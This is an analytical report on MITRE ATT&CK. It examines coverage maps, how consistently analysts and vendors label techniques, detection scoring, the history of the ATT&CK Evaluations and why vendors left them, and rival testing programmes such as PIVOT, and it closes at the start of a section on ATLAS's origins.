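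Private money comes in largely through the Center. Its members propose projects, choose which ones to join, and pay for the research, and MITRE publishes the results for everyone. The Center counts 52 projects in six years, the largest being Secure AI, which extends ATLAS. In January 2026, for example, MITRE announced that the Center had linked a widely used list of cloud security measures to ATT&CK techniques, working with Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

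Members have reasons to pay for the Center's research even though their competitors can use it free. One member, whom the Center quotes anonymously, said it had used the projects to develop a product against insider threats "faster and more efficiently than we could have on our own". Members also influence which problems the Center works on. The ten in its top tier each have a seat on the Center's advisory council. They include four banks and a hospital company as well as firms that sell security products, so both buyers and sellers of these products help steer the research.

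The ATT&CK Advisory Council, announced on 25 February 2026, is a separate body that advises MITRE on strategy, content, methodology, quality standards and the programme's long-term sustainability. MITRE calls it independent, but two of its 12 members work for MITRE, including Pennington. Six come from companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Recorded Future, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. The other four come from JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, CISA and Purdue University.

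Half the council therefore works for companies whose products may be judged by ATT&CK coverage. These members are worth consulting because they know the catalogue well and see many attacks, but they could also benefit from changes that favour what their products already detect. MITRE limits that risk by making the final decision itself, so users depend on its judgement and its ability to keep paying for the work.

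### Weighing the explanations

MITRE attributes ATT&CK's success to its design. Strom and colleagues credit its basis in real threat information and the two uses that drove its development, adversary emulation and better measurement of defensive coverage. The kill chain's crowded last phase supports this explanation, as does Capital One's experience, where one employee got useful results from the catalogue alone. But ATT&CK was already widely used when MITRE had to reorganise it in 2020 to correct obvious design faults.

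Timing probably mattered about as much. To notice many ATT&CK techniques, a defender needs the kind of records that EDR products keep. A company with only a firewall and antivirus could have done much less with the catalogue. By 2017, Route Fifty was reporting a general acceptance that companies couldn't keep every intruder out, and vendors such as Endgame needed a way to show what their products did once an intruder was inside. Endpoint products have since become central to defenders' work. In the SANS survey, 86% of respondents said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, more than for any other source. This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody can check how ATT&CK would have fared five years earlier.

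ATT&CK was easier for vendors to adopt because MITRE had no rival product to sell. A vendor that adopted Mandiant's terms would have been advertising a competitor. Richard Struse of Tidal Cyber, who sits on the Advisory Council, attributes ATT&CK's value to its "non-commercial, public-interest spirit".

CAPEC is the best reason not to overstate these advantages. It too was free, had government backing and MITRE's support, and had an eight-year head start, yet it didn't become the common language for describing intrusions. Its subject was different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a neutral publisher and an official sponsor are not enough when a catalogue doesn't fit the work people need to do.

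Official endorsement also came late. Vendors were building ATT&CK into products by 2017, and the McAfee survey came out before CISA published its first mapping guide. CISA's earlier advisories may have helped, but the order of events suggests that the first users adopted ATT&CK because it was useful and well timed, and that many of the rest followed because others were already using it. CISA probably mattered more to later adopters, such as small utilities, which had no analysts of their own to choose a vocabulary.

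## Does the same ATT&CK label mean the same thing to different users?

A shared list removes the need for translation only if people apply its labels in the same way. Detection engineers depend heavily on this consistency because they use labels from other people's reports to make claims about their own company's defences.

### From a report to a coloured cell

Suppose an engineer at a water company wants to prepare for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has broken into American infrastructure. The work has six steps:

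1. The engineer reads the intelligence. According to MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* page, the group used wevtutil, a Windows program for managing event logs, to extract information from the logs.
2. The engineer notes the technique, which MITRE gives as Data from Local System (T1005).
3. The engineer checks that the company keeps the necessary log data, in this case a record of each program that starts and the command that started it.
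4. The engineer writes a rule that raises an alert on the behaviour, or borrows one and adapts it to the company's log format.
5. The engineer runs the command on a test machine to see whether the alert appears.
6. The engineer colours the cell for T1005 green on the company's coverage map.

Mistakes at any of these steps are easy to miss. SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (digital fingerprints of files). Proxy logs don't contain hashes, so the search ran normally but could never have found anything. Some kinds of record also help to detect far more ATT&CK techniques than others. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* ranks records of program starts first, with 452 techniques, which must include sub-techniques, and records of commands second, with 209.

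A rule for a program can also cover only some of its uses. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a wevtutil rule for Carbon Black, an endpoint product. The rule is labelled Indicator Removal (T1070) and raises an alert when someone runs wevtutil with a command that begins with "cl", for clearing logs. An intruder who copied the logs, as Volt Typhoon did, would normally not trigger it.

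Tests have the same limitation. *Welcome to my sigma redcannary cover project*, by frack113, matches Atomic Red Team tests to Sigma rules. The test that compresses files with WinZip on Windows has a matching rule, but the one that uses gzip on Linux and macOS has none. A company that ran only the WinZip test would get a reassuring result and miss this gap.

The coloured cell hides most of this. A SANS scorecard for detection teams therefore asks for separate ratings of data quality, visibility and detection.

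### Why one rule doesn't cover a technique

Strom and colleagues illustrate the problem with ipconfig, a command that displays a Windows computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network they have entered, so ATT&CK lists it under System Network Configuration Discovery. Support staff also run it when a connection fails. An alert for every use would overwhelm analysts, and Strom and colleagues suggest that a stored record may be enough "coverage", because analysts can consult it later.

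Even that record may not cover the technique, because an intruder can get the same details from the PowerShell command Get-NetIPConfiguration. One company might reasonably colour the cell green because it logs ipconfig. Another with identical records might just as reasonably leave it red because it has no alert, or because it doesn't log the PowerShell command.

Valid Accounts raises a similar difficulty. A company should keep login records, but employees log in with valid accounts all day, so a login on its own rarely justifies an alert.

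Strom and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what coverage means, including whether collecting data is enough, how many rules a technique needs and whether preventive measures count. They expect anyone who maps to ATT&CK to be able to explain which procedures they cover, but a coverage percentage doesn't show which procedures those are.

### What three products covered

Virkud and colleagues studied how security products use the labels. They compared the detection rules that Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic had in October 2022 with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques. Splunk and Elastic collect logs from across a network, but both also have rules for endpoint activity. The researchers analysed Sigma separately because its rules come from many contributors and may vary in quality. They ignored sub-techniques, which the products seldom used as labels.

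| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic | Sigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules with ATT&CK labels | 867 | 911 | 473 | 2,195 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 | 100 | 92 | 151 |
| Coverage | 55% | 52% | 48% | 79% |
| Coverage from high-risk rules only | – | 25% | 26% | – |

The last row uses the vendors' own risk scores, which combine the likelihood that an alert is a real attack with the damage the attack could do. Analysts usually handle high-scoring alerts first. Without the low-risk and medium-risk rules, coverage falls by about half for both Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black rates severity instead of risk, and its coverage falls only to 46% when just the high-severity rules are counted. The amount of padding in a coverage figure therefore depends partly on how the vendor scores its rules.

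A technique also counts as covered whether it has one rule or a hundred. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, the misuse of trusted Windows programs to run malicious code (T1218). In each product, roughly a tenth of techniques had only one rule. One Splunk rule had six technique labels, so it could mark six techniques as covered by itself.

### The techniques without a rule

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques, so a customer who bought all three would still have covered only 72% of them. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 techniques and looked for reasons why the products had no rules for them. Some techniques had more than one reason, so the counts below add up to more than 53.

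| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The suggested detection works poorly | 21 | Execution Guardrails |
| The target is not an endpoint | 13 | Compromise Infrastructure |
| Detection depends on the customer's own services | 9 | Steal Application Access Token |
| The suggested detection is too vague | 9 | Data from Configuration Repository |
| The activity happens on third-party platforms | 8 | Gather Victim Org Information |
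| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 | Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure |
| The activity is in hardware or firmware | 3 | Hardware Additions |
| The activity involves removable media | 3 | Data from Removable Media |
| The technique depends on human behaviour | 1 | Phishing for Information |
| Unknown | 2 | Browser Information Discovery |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable. When an intruder reads a company's social media pages to learn about its staff, software on the company's computers has nothing to record. MITRE admits that the detection it suggests is ineffective for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. A vendor could still write rules for these techniques to raise its coverage, but customers would get more false alarms.

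Virkud and colleagues conclude that many techniques are difficult, if not impossible, to turn into effective rules. "Impossible" may be too strong for some of them. The three vendors together covered 138 techniques and Sigma covered 151, so Sigma must have had rules for at least 13 of the 53 that no vendor covered, though those rules may be noisy or rely on other kinds of log. The reasons in the table are the researchers' inferences, and a vendor may have left a technique out because it had other priorities.

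### The same threat with different labels

To compare how products label the same threats, Virkud and colleagues searched the products' rule descriptions for named malware, software flaws, campaigns and attacker groups. They found 37 that at least two products mentioned.

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products had a technique label in common. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that appeared in all three rule sets, the three products agreed on 4 of 141 labels. For the criminal group FIN7, they used 14 different labels and shared none.

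These figures exaggerate the disagreement, as the researchers partly acknowledge. FIN7 does many things during an intrusion, so two vendors may have written rules for different actions, which should have different labels. Rules that detect the same action are better evidence, and the study gives several examples.

| Behaviour | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaining administrator rights through CVE-2021-4034, a Linux flaw | Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; Hijack Execution Flow |
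| Taking over another user's rights with Meterpreter, an attack tool | Access Token Manipulation | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Create or Modify System Process | Access Token Manipulation |
| Running nslookup, which looks up internet addresses, with certain options | – | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Application Layer Protocol |

In the Meterpreter case, one command would trigger all three rules. Each label is defensible, because the intruder uses a command interpreter to take over the other user's rights.

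The different labels in the nslookup case could mislead an analyst. The Splunk and Elastic rules are almost identical, but Splunk's label belongs to the Exfiltration tactic and Elastic's belongs to Command and Control. From the same log entry, a Splunk user might conclude that the intruder was stealing data, while an Elastic user might conclude that the intruder was sending instructions to the computer.

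Labels can also be inconsistent within one company. Carbon Black had two rules for suspicious programs started by lsass.exe, the Windows login process. Every event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader one had the label for credential dumping.

The study covers three products at a single date, all with rules the researchers could see, and both the products and ATT&CK have changed since. The overlap between techniques is probably the most lasting problem, because it comes from the techniques' definitions.

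### Do people agree when they read the same report?

Vendors write their own rules, so some variation is natural. A more direct test is to give two people the same text to label. Labelling is hard because, as *TRACE-CTI* (2026) points out, the evidence for one behaviour may be spread over several sentences, and writers describe the same behaviour in different ways.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Three studies from 2026 fall in that range:

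- In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), researchers labelled sentences from the summaries of 83 incident reports. Mean kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, but 49 of the techniques failed to exceed the study's quality threshold of 0.7.
- For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked 147 existing technique labels from 25 reports and reached a weighted kappa of 0.67. The weighting gives partial credit for near agreement. They only had to judge each label, which is presumably easier than choosing one from hundreds.
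- Annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached 0.76. They had a written guide with rules for the difficult cases and practised on examples first.

The group with the guide and practice examples had the highest score. The studies used different texts and tasks, so this is only weak evidence that training helps. Still, one would expect this result if vague boundaries cause much of the disagreement.

These averages can also hide how often one reader notices something that another misses. *CTI-HAL* (2025) reports an average of 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, for reports on the Russian group APT29. On one of these reports, one annotator made 22 annotations and the other 19. By one way of matching the passages, they had 11 in common and gave 8 of those the same label, so they fully agreed on 8 of about 30 passages. Alpha was still 0.67, apparently because it measures agreement only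 on the passages that both had marked.

All of these annotators were preparing research datasets, so they had reason to be careful. An analyst labelling a report at the end of an incident may well be less consistent.

Language models have trouble with some of the same distinctions. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used several models to judge which techniques appear in standard network traffic datasets. In one dataset, the models split two against two on 34 mappings. In two others, the ties typically involved techniques that leave similar traces, such as Application Layer Protocol and Exfiltration Over C2 Channel, both of which can use ordinary web traffic. Splunk and Elastic disagreed similarly over nslookup, with one choosing a command-and-control label and the other an exfiltration label. The study dropped 12 techniques,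 17.6% of its starting list, because the disagreements remained unresolved.

Automation can make labelling faster and perhaps more uniform, but it can't settle what a vague definition means. If every company used the same model, their labels would match even where the label was a poor fit.

People can still disagree after labelling a technique, when they decide what to do about it. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), two researchers independently linked techniques to measures for securing the software supply chain. They disagreed 26 times, and a third researcher resolved the disagreements.

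### Scoring the rules themselves

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to make coverage a more reliable measure by examining the detection rules behind each cell. Its main project, Summiting the Pyramid, scores rules by how hard they are to evade. The idea comes from David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the clues defenders look for by how hard they are for an attacker to change.

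Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0* has five levels. In simplified form, they run as follows:

| Level | What the rule relies on |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Short-lived values, such as a file name |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings |
| 3 | A tool already on the victim's system |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some ways of carrying out the technique |
| 5 | Behaviour that the technique always requires |

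A second scale records where the log data comes from, such as an application or the protected core of the operating system, because intruders can tamper with some logs more easily than others.

One of the Elastic rules in the Virkud study shows why such scores are useful. It detects email traffic on port 26, an unusual port that one malware family used. The malware's author could avoid the rule by changing the port, yet the rule counts as much on a coverage map as one that is very hard to avoid.

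Analysts may start ignoring a rule that reacts to ordinary activity, even if the rule is hard to evade. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) therefore scores both a rule's robustness and its precision, which is how well it separates malicious from normal activity.

The September 2026 version of the project Feffer presents also counts how many ways of carrying out a technique the rules can detect. For example, an intruder can create a Windows scheduled task with PowerShell, schtasks.exe, an XML file or an edit to the Registry (the Windows settings database). If a technique has eight known variants and the rules detect two, its "implementation coverage" is 2/8. A free calculator reads a company's Sigma rules and works out all three measures. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also applied these ideas to Volt Typhoon, and reports that high technique coverage can hide gaps in variant coverage,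 robustness and precision.

A score of 2/8 is much more informative than a green cell, but it still depends on the list of variants, which the Center compiled from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team with the help of a language model. If an attacker finds a ninth variant, the true score is lower than the calculated one. The project's log data also comes from Windows, so the method is less useful for cloud services or Macs.

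### When the behaviour looks innocent

Better scores don't solve the ipconfig problem, where the defender can see the action but can't tell who is behind it. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls a technique ambiguous if the usual records are not enough to show whether the intent is malicious.

They recommend looking at three kinds of context. For ipconfig, peripheral context might include who ran the command and when. Chain-level context covers what happened before and after it, and technique-level context covers the details of the command itself. It's normal for a support engineer to run ipconfig during a call. If an accountant's computer runs it at 3 a.m. and then connects to a series of servers, somebody should investigate.

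Some products already combine signals in this way. A rule in Splunk's *Analytics Story* on Volt Typhoon adds up the risk scores of related events, so several weak signals can together justify an alert.

Context requires more log data, which costs money to store and time to search. Cunningham and Feffer look for the smallest set of records that can separate malicious from innocent use with enough detail, speed and reliability to be worth collecting. They rank log sources on six measures:

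- fidelity, or how detailed and exact the data is
- noise, or how much data the source produces
- timeliness, or how soon the record arrives
- robustness, or how hard detection is to evade
- coverage, or how many variants the source can reveal
- context, or how much the source helps to establish intent

They keep cost separate because it differs between companies. Citigroup, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and other members of the Center helped test the scoring. Cunningham and Feffer now want other defenders to report whether false alarms and missed attacks fall when they use the scoring, which would be better evidence than the scores.

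### Did MITRE ever offer a checklist?

MITRE's defenders say it never recommended the use that critics of coverage attack. Strom and colleagues say ATT&CK is "not intended to provide a checklist" and that covering every technique is unrealistic. MITRE also warns users in its guidance not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique.

Practitioners often give the same advice. Red Canary's *Avoiding common ATT&CK pitfalls* tells defenders not to build alerts for every technique. The company's engineers split PowerShell into smaller problems, starting with commands that download and run code. Jon Baker, in Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?* (2026), says that claiming to cover Command and Scripting Interpreter is virtually meaningless without details. He would treat any detection not tested recently as unknown. Baker spent 23 years at MITRE and now works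 for AttackIQ, a vendor that promotes this kind of testing, so he has a stake in the argument. He also admits that the community still has no agreed definition of "covered".

Virkud and colleagues largely accept this defence. They blame the market, where vendors need sales pitches and consultants need advice to sell. Staff at a cyber-risk company told them that customers chose products based on advertised ATT&CK coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". They recommend that MITRE do more to discourage misuse.

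MITRE's practice has been less clear than its warnings. Its design paper rejects checklists, but also lists comparing products' coverage as one of ATT&CK's uses. In January 2024, MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* counted the rules for each technique in four public rule sets and noted that one rule may count for several techniques. Readers could reasonably take this as permission to compare totals.

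Some public bodies use a checklist, such as the one the Western Australian government's security operations centre publishes for organisations to assess their own log data and detection rules. This checklist, *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, also says vendors should report their detection coverage every month. A checklist like this can help a small agency notice that it has no login records, but it can't show whether the agency's detection rules work.

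One MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that inconsistent labels might be a good thing. This is partly right for communication, because an analyst who sees an unexpected label on an alert can read the rule and the command that triggered it, then correct the interpretation. Agreement of around 0.7 is also good enough for finding related reports or seeing which techniques are common. But analysts can still guess wrong, as the nslookup example shows, especially if they are inexperienced and trust the label.

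Inconsistent labels are a bigger problem in coverage scores, which add up the labels and discard the details a reader would need to correct them. If two vendors can label the same action differently, the gap between 52% and 55% coverage is almost no evidence of which product is better. Baker suggests buyers ask which techniques a product covers on which platforms, how recently someone tested it, why the vendor chose those techniques, and whether "covered" means the product blocks the attack, raises an alert or only logs it.

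## What did the ATT&CK Evaluations achieve, and why did large vendors leave?

In the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE attacks security products on a test network and publishes what each product blocked, raised an alert about or only logged. Baker wants buyers to ask about these distinctions. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE publishes all the results, including the poor ones. The main series, Enterprise, began with EDR products and now also covers tools that monitor email, cloud services and user accounts.

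### How a round works

The steps below combine two sources. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives MITRE's own account. *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, describes the 2024 round.

1. MITRE chooses one or more real groups of attackers and studies public reports and samples of their malware.
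2. It names the attackers months before the test, so vendors can prepare.
3. Its red team builds similar tools and plans a complete break-in. The plan consists of steps and smaller sub-steps, each with an ATT&CK label.
4. MITRE runs the attack without letting the product stop it, and records what the product reports at each sub-step.
5. The vendor gets a day to change settings or add detection rules, and MITRE repeats parts of the attack. It marks any detection that appeared only after a change.
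6. In separate protection tests, the product may block the attack.
7. MITRE publishes the results, with screenshots, but gives no scores or ranks.

For each sub-step, MITRE also records how much the product understood. Suppose the intruder copies passwords from the memory of lsass.exe. The 2022 round had five possible results:

- **None:** the product has no record of the action.
- **Telemetry:** a log entry shows that a program read the memory, but there is no alert.
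- **General:** an alert marks the action as malicious without explaining it.
- **Tactic:** the alert also gives the goal, credential theft.
- **Technique:** the alert gives both the goal and the method, credential dumping.

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article from October 2026, calls this an open-book test. A detection that appears only after a configuration change shows that the vendor can make the product catch an attack the vendor already knows about. That is useful to customers whose staff can make the same changes, but other customers get the factory settings. The article also quotes a marketer at the vendor Exabeam on "MITRE Mode", a set-up that nobody would use in a real network.

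The open-book format makes sense if the purpose is to improve products, but much less if buyers treat the results as exam marks. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that vendors can upgrade their products both while preparing and after they see the results.

The first round probably took place in 2018. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the published data from the first four rounds, dates it to that year, with 12 participants. Trifiletti, writing shortly before the December 2025 results, also refers to the "past eight years". Infosecurity Magazine and Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) date the first round to 2019. Writers also disagree on the year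 of the third round, so some of the confusion may come from the gap between testing and publication. In the first round, MITRE emulated APT3, the same group it had imitated in a private test requested by Endgame.

### One set of results, two percentages

MITRE publishes counts, so any percentage in an advertisement is somebody else's calculation. The table shows invented results for one product.

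| Sub-step | First run | After configuration changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee opens a malicious attachment | Technique | Technique |
| The attachment starts a script | Technique | Technique |
| The intruder copies a password from memory | General | Technique |
| The intruder logs in to a server | Telemetry | Telemetry |
| The intruder packs files into an archive | None | Telemetry |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 100% detection, because after the changes the product has at least a log entry for each of the five sub-steps. A competitor can also truthfully say that the product explained only 40% of the attack, because just two of the five sub-steps produced a Tactic or Technique alert on the first run.

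The real claims vary just as much. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed to have detected 100% of the attack's 20 steps. Those steps contained 174 sub-steps, and Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike had recorded 152 of them (87%) and raised an alarm for 64 (37%).

According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks was the only company to claim a perfect score in 2023, yet CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% because they counted logged actions as detections. Sophos advertised 100% detection in the 2025 round, but a footnote limited the claim to the run after configuration changes.

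In the 2020 round, MITRE counted every detection, including several for the same sub-step, so a vendor could have claimed a detection rate above 100%. With 29 products and 174 sub-steps, there were at most 5,046 sub-steps to detect across all products, but the published data contains 7,350 detections. In 2022, MITRE changed the rule to count only the most detailed detection for each sub-step.

Forrester advises buyers not to trust claims of 100%. It suspects vendors of showing only the flattering results, using settings unrealistic for a real network, or treating a learning exercise as a competition. It also points out that some tested techniques, such as opening a Unix shell, can be harmless. As with ipconfig, a product could sensibly record each use without raising an alert.

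### What other people found in the data

Shen and colleagues tested whether products could follow an attack from one action to the next. They drew the 2022 attacks as graphs, linking two actions if, for instance, the first created a file that the second used. If a product had missed an important action, its graph broke into pieces. The graph stayed connected for 25 of the 30 products, so most had recorded enough for an analyst to reconstruct the attack.

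Products that recorded an attack didn't always stop it. In one protection test, which began with a malicious Word document, 21 of 22 products eventually blocked the attack, but only 12 did when the intruder just copied system data. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to context, because copying system data looks much more suspicious when the product has detected a malicious download a minute earlier. On Linux, 9 of 17 products blocked the attack.

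The products seem to have improved between the 2020 and 2022 rounds. Averaged across techniques, the share of recorded actions that also raised an alarm rose from about 70% to 86%. AhnLab, one of the weakest participants in 2020, recorded 52% of the sub-steps that year and 76% in 2022. In *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, which announced the company's withdrawal, Selvaraj (2025) says the tests had been "instrumental in helping us improve our products".

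It is hard to say how much of the gain was real, because MITRE emulated different attackers in the two rounds. Clancy himself warns against using the results to measure progress over time. For example, every product recorded the technique Archive Collected Data in 2020, but only one of 30 did in 2022, probably because the second attack packed its files differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage, which is also the reason for the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's work on variants.

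They also complained that the published data contained no count of false alarms. A product could therefore improve its result by raising alerts about nearly everything, and readers could not tell from the data.

### What MITRE changed in 2024 and 2025

MITRE's 2024 evaluation focused on ransomware on Windows and Linux and North Korean attacks on Macs (MITRE, 2024). This time, to test for false alarms, MITRE's testers added harmless activity to the attacks and counted each product's alerts.

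Alert counts varied widely between products. In a later analysis, Forrester reported that one product had raised over a million alerts across three scenarios. Even the totals for alerts rated high or critical ranged from under 10 to over 5,000. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the Evaluations, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

According to Techzine, the changes backfired because some vendors chose settings that turned harmless noise into alerts. That complaint is mainly about the vendors, and readers could at least now see the excess alerts in the published results. Techzine also criticizes the test's design, reporting that a product could be penalized twice for one missed alert because some results depended on success at an earlier stage.

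MITRE (2025) published the next round on 10 December 2025. It emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff and abusing their accounts, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The round had several new features:

- **Cloud:** MITRE attacked cloud services for the first time, and the attack included abuse of single sign-on, which lets staff reach many services with one login.
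- **Reconnaissance:** products could earn credit for noticing the attackers' early efforts to gather information.
- **Alert quality:** MITRE gave more weight to alerts that were accurate and told analysts enough to act.
- **Unmanaged devices:** some computers on the network had no security software, as happens when staff or contractors bring their own. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* calls these a blind spot for many of the vendors.

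One protection test consisted entirely of harmless activity, and three vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to tell the attack from an administrator's legitimate work. Forrester also found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. The vendors with few alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they may have grouped related alerts into one case. Sophos's 100% does not show buyers that it blocked harmless activity or raised hundreds of alerts per scenario.

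Techzine considered the 2025 test too easy, because the average detection rate was almost 100%. That figure seems to depend on generous counting. IT-Administrator recounted the results using only Tactic and Technique alerts that needed no configuration change:

| Strict count, 2025 | Mustang Panda | Scattered Spider | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-steps | 28 | 62 | 90 |
| Median product | 19 | 21 | 33 |
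| Weakest product | – | – | 10 |
| Strongest products (three) | – | – | 89–90 |

By this measure the test was hard, especially the cloud-heavy Scattered Spider scenario. One product explained 23 of the 28 sub-steps in the Mustang Panda attack but none of the 62 in the Scattered Spider attack. Its combined total would hide that difference.

The three strongest products also raised no false alarms in these tests, so Forrester's general suspicion of near-perfect results looks a little too broad here, although the vendors could have tuned their products for two attackers they knew were coming. The recount does support Forrester's practical advice to look at the data and ignore the advertisements.

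### Why vendors left

Participation peaked in 2022 and then fell by almost two-thirds in three years.

| Round | Emulated attackers | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 |
| 2024 | CL0P, LockBit and North Korean attackers | 19 |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 |

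The 2023 figure comes from Techzine. Other counts give 30 participants or 31 registrations, which makes no difference to the trend.

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave similar reasons, and none criticised the test. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on new products and its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks spoke of speeding up innovation.

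Clancy accepted that taking part uses a lot of staff time, but he also gave reasons that lay with MITRE. He said his team tries to make each test harder than the last and may have gone too far, and that MITRE had let lapse a forum where vendors helped set each test's aims. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, pointed to the new alert counts and the move into the cloud, both of which demand more work from vendors.

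Others thought the tests had become mostly marketing. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity without improving security. CrowdStrike took part in 2025, so he was not defending a decision to stay out.

More than half of the fall came in 2024, before MITRE tested the cloud and before the three large companies withdrew, so the difficulty of the 2025 test can't explain that part. The alert counts and the fading of the forum fit the dates better, because the counts began in 2024 and Clancy says the forum faded over "the last couple of years".

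The three companies also had little left to gain. SentinelOne had raised alerts on 108 of 109 sub-steps in 2022, Palo Alto Networks had claimed its perfect score in 2023, and Microsoft was still using its results in advertising in December 2024. Another excellent result would hardly have changed their reputations, but a poor one would have helped their competitors. This is an inference, and none of the companies has said it.

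Lack of time can't fully explain why Palo Alto Networks left, since it entered at least three other product tests in 2026. Those tests may have needed less work, but the company evidently still saw some value in independent testing.

### The 2026 round and PIVOT

MITRE promised changes for 2026. Clancy said he would bring back the vendor forum, and an event notice, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". If the framework produces public scores, MITRE will abandon a policy it has held since the start, and vendors will find it harder to invent their own percentages. "No vendor-controlled results" may mean an end to configuration changes during the test, or something narrower.

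The round does have participants, including the Canadian security company Field Effect (2026), which announced in May that it would take part without adjusting its product for the scenario. No results were public by mid-October, which is unsurprising because MITRE published the results of the previous two rounds in December.

Meanwhile, several vendors have joined a competing programme. SE Labs, a British testing company, launched PIVOT on 15 September 2026 with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, SE Labs' testers had been attacking the products since July and expected to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. All five vendors had taken part in MITRE's tests, and CrowdStrike and Sophos were in the 2025 round, so joining PIVOT doesn't have to mean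 leaving MITRE. Microsoft and SentinelOne are not among the five.

PIVOT differs from the Evaluations in two ways. SE Labs keeps the emulated groups secret until testing ends, as its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* explains, so vendors can't prepare for a particular attacker. SE Labs will also rank the products and let analysts at Forrester and its competitor Gartner examine the evidence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026).

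In a statement from SE Labs, Simon Reed of Sophos praised PIVOT for showing which products work and are "not just tuning for test conditions". That fairly describes PIVOT's aim, but the praise is awkward coming from Sophos, whose own 100% result came from the run after configuration changes. Nobody outside the programme can judge PIVOT yet, because SE Labs ran the pilot privately and the first public results are not out yet.

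### Does the vocabulary depend on the tests?

Vendors were building ATT&CK into their products by 2017, before the first public round of the Evaluations, so its early adoption didn't depend on them. Its use doesn't seem to depend on them now either. This year AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, ran 14 products through 50 attack scenarios modelled on the ATT&CK Enterprise matrix. It gave its top certification to 11 of the products, including Palo Alto Networks' product (AV-Comparatives, 2026). A vendor can therefore leave MITRE's Evaluations and still be tested against attacks based on ATT&CK.

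IT-Administrator suggests that buyers accept any independent test from the past three years, whether it comes from MITRE, AV-Comparatives, SE Labs or the German tester AV-TEST. A buyer who insisted on a MITRE result would now exclude much of the market.

These tests are imperfect substitutes, however. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the three products that fell short. Its separate detection test distinguishes alerts from log entries, much as MITRE does, but there too AV-Comparatives (2026) lists only the nine products that passed. MITRE publishes the weakest participant's results next to the strongest's, which helps buyers but may also keep some vendors away.

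## Where did ATLAS come from, and who decides what goes into it?

ATLAS grew out of interviews by Microsoft staff. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning systems. At each one they spoke to the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, though in small organisations one person sometimes did both jobs.

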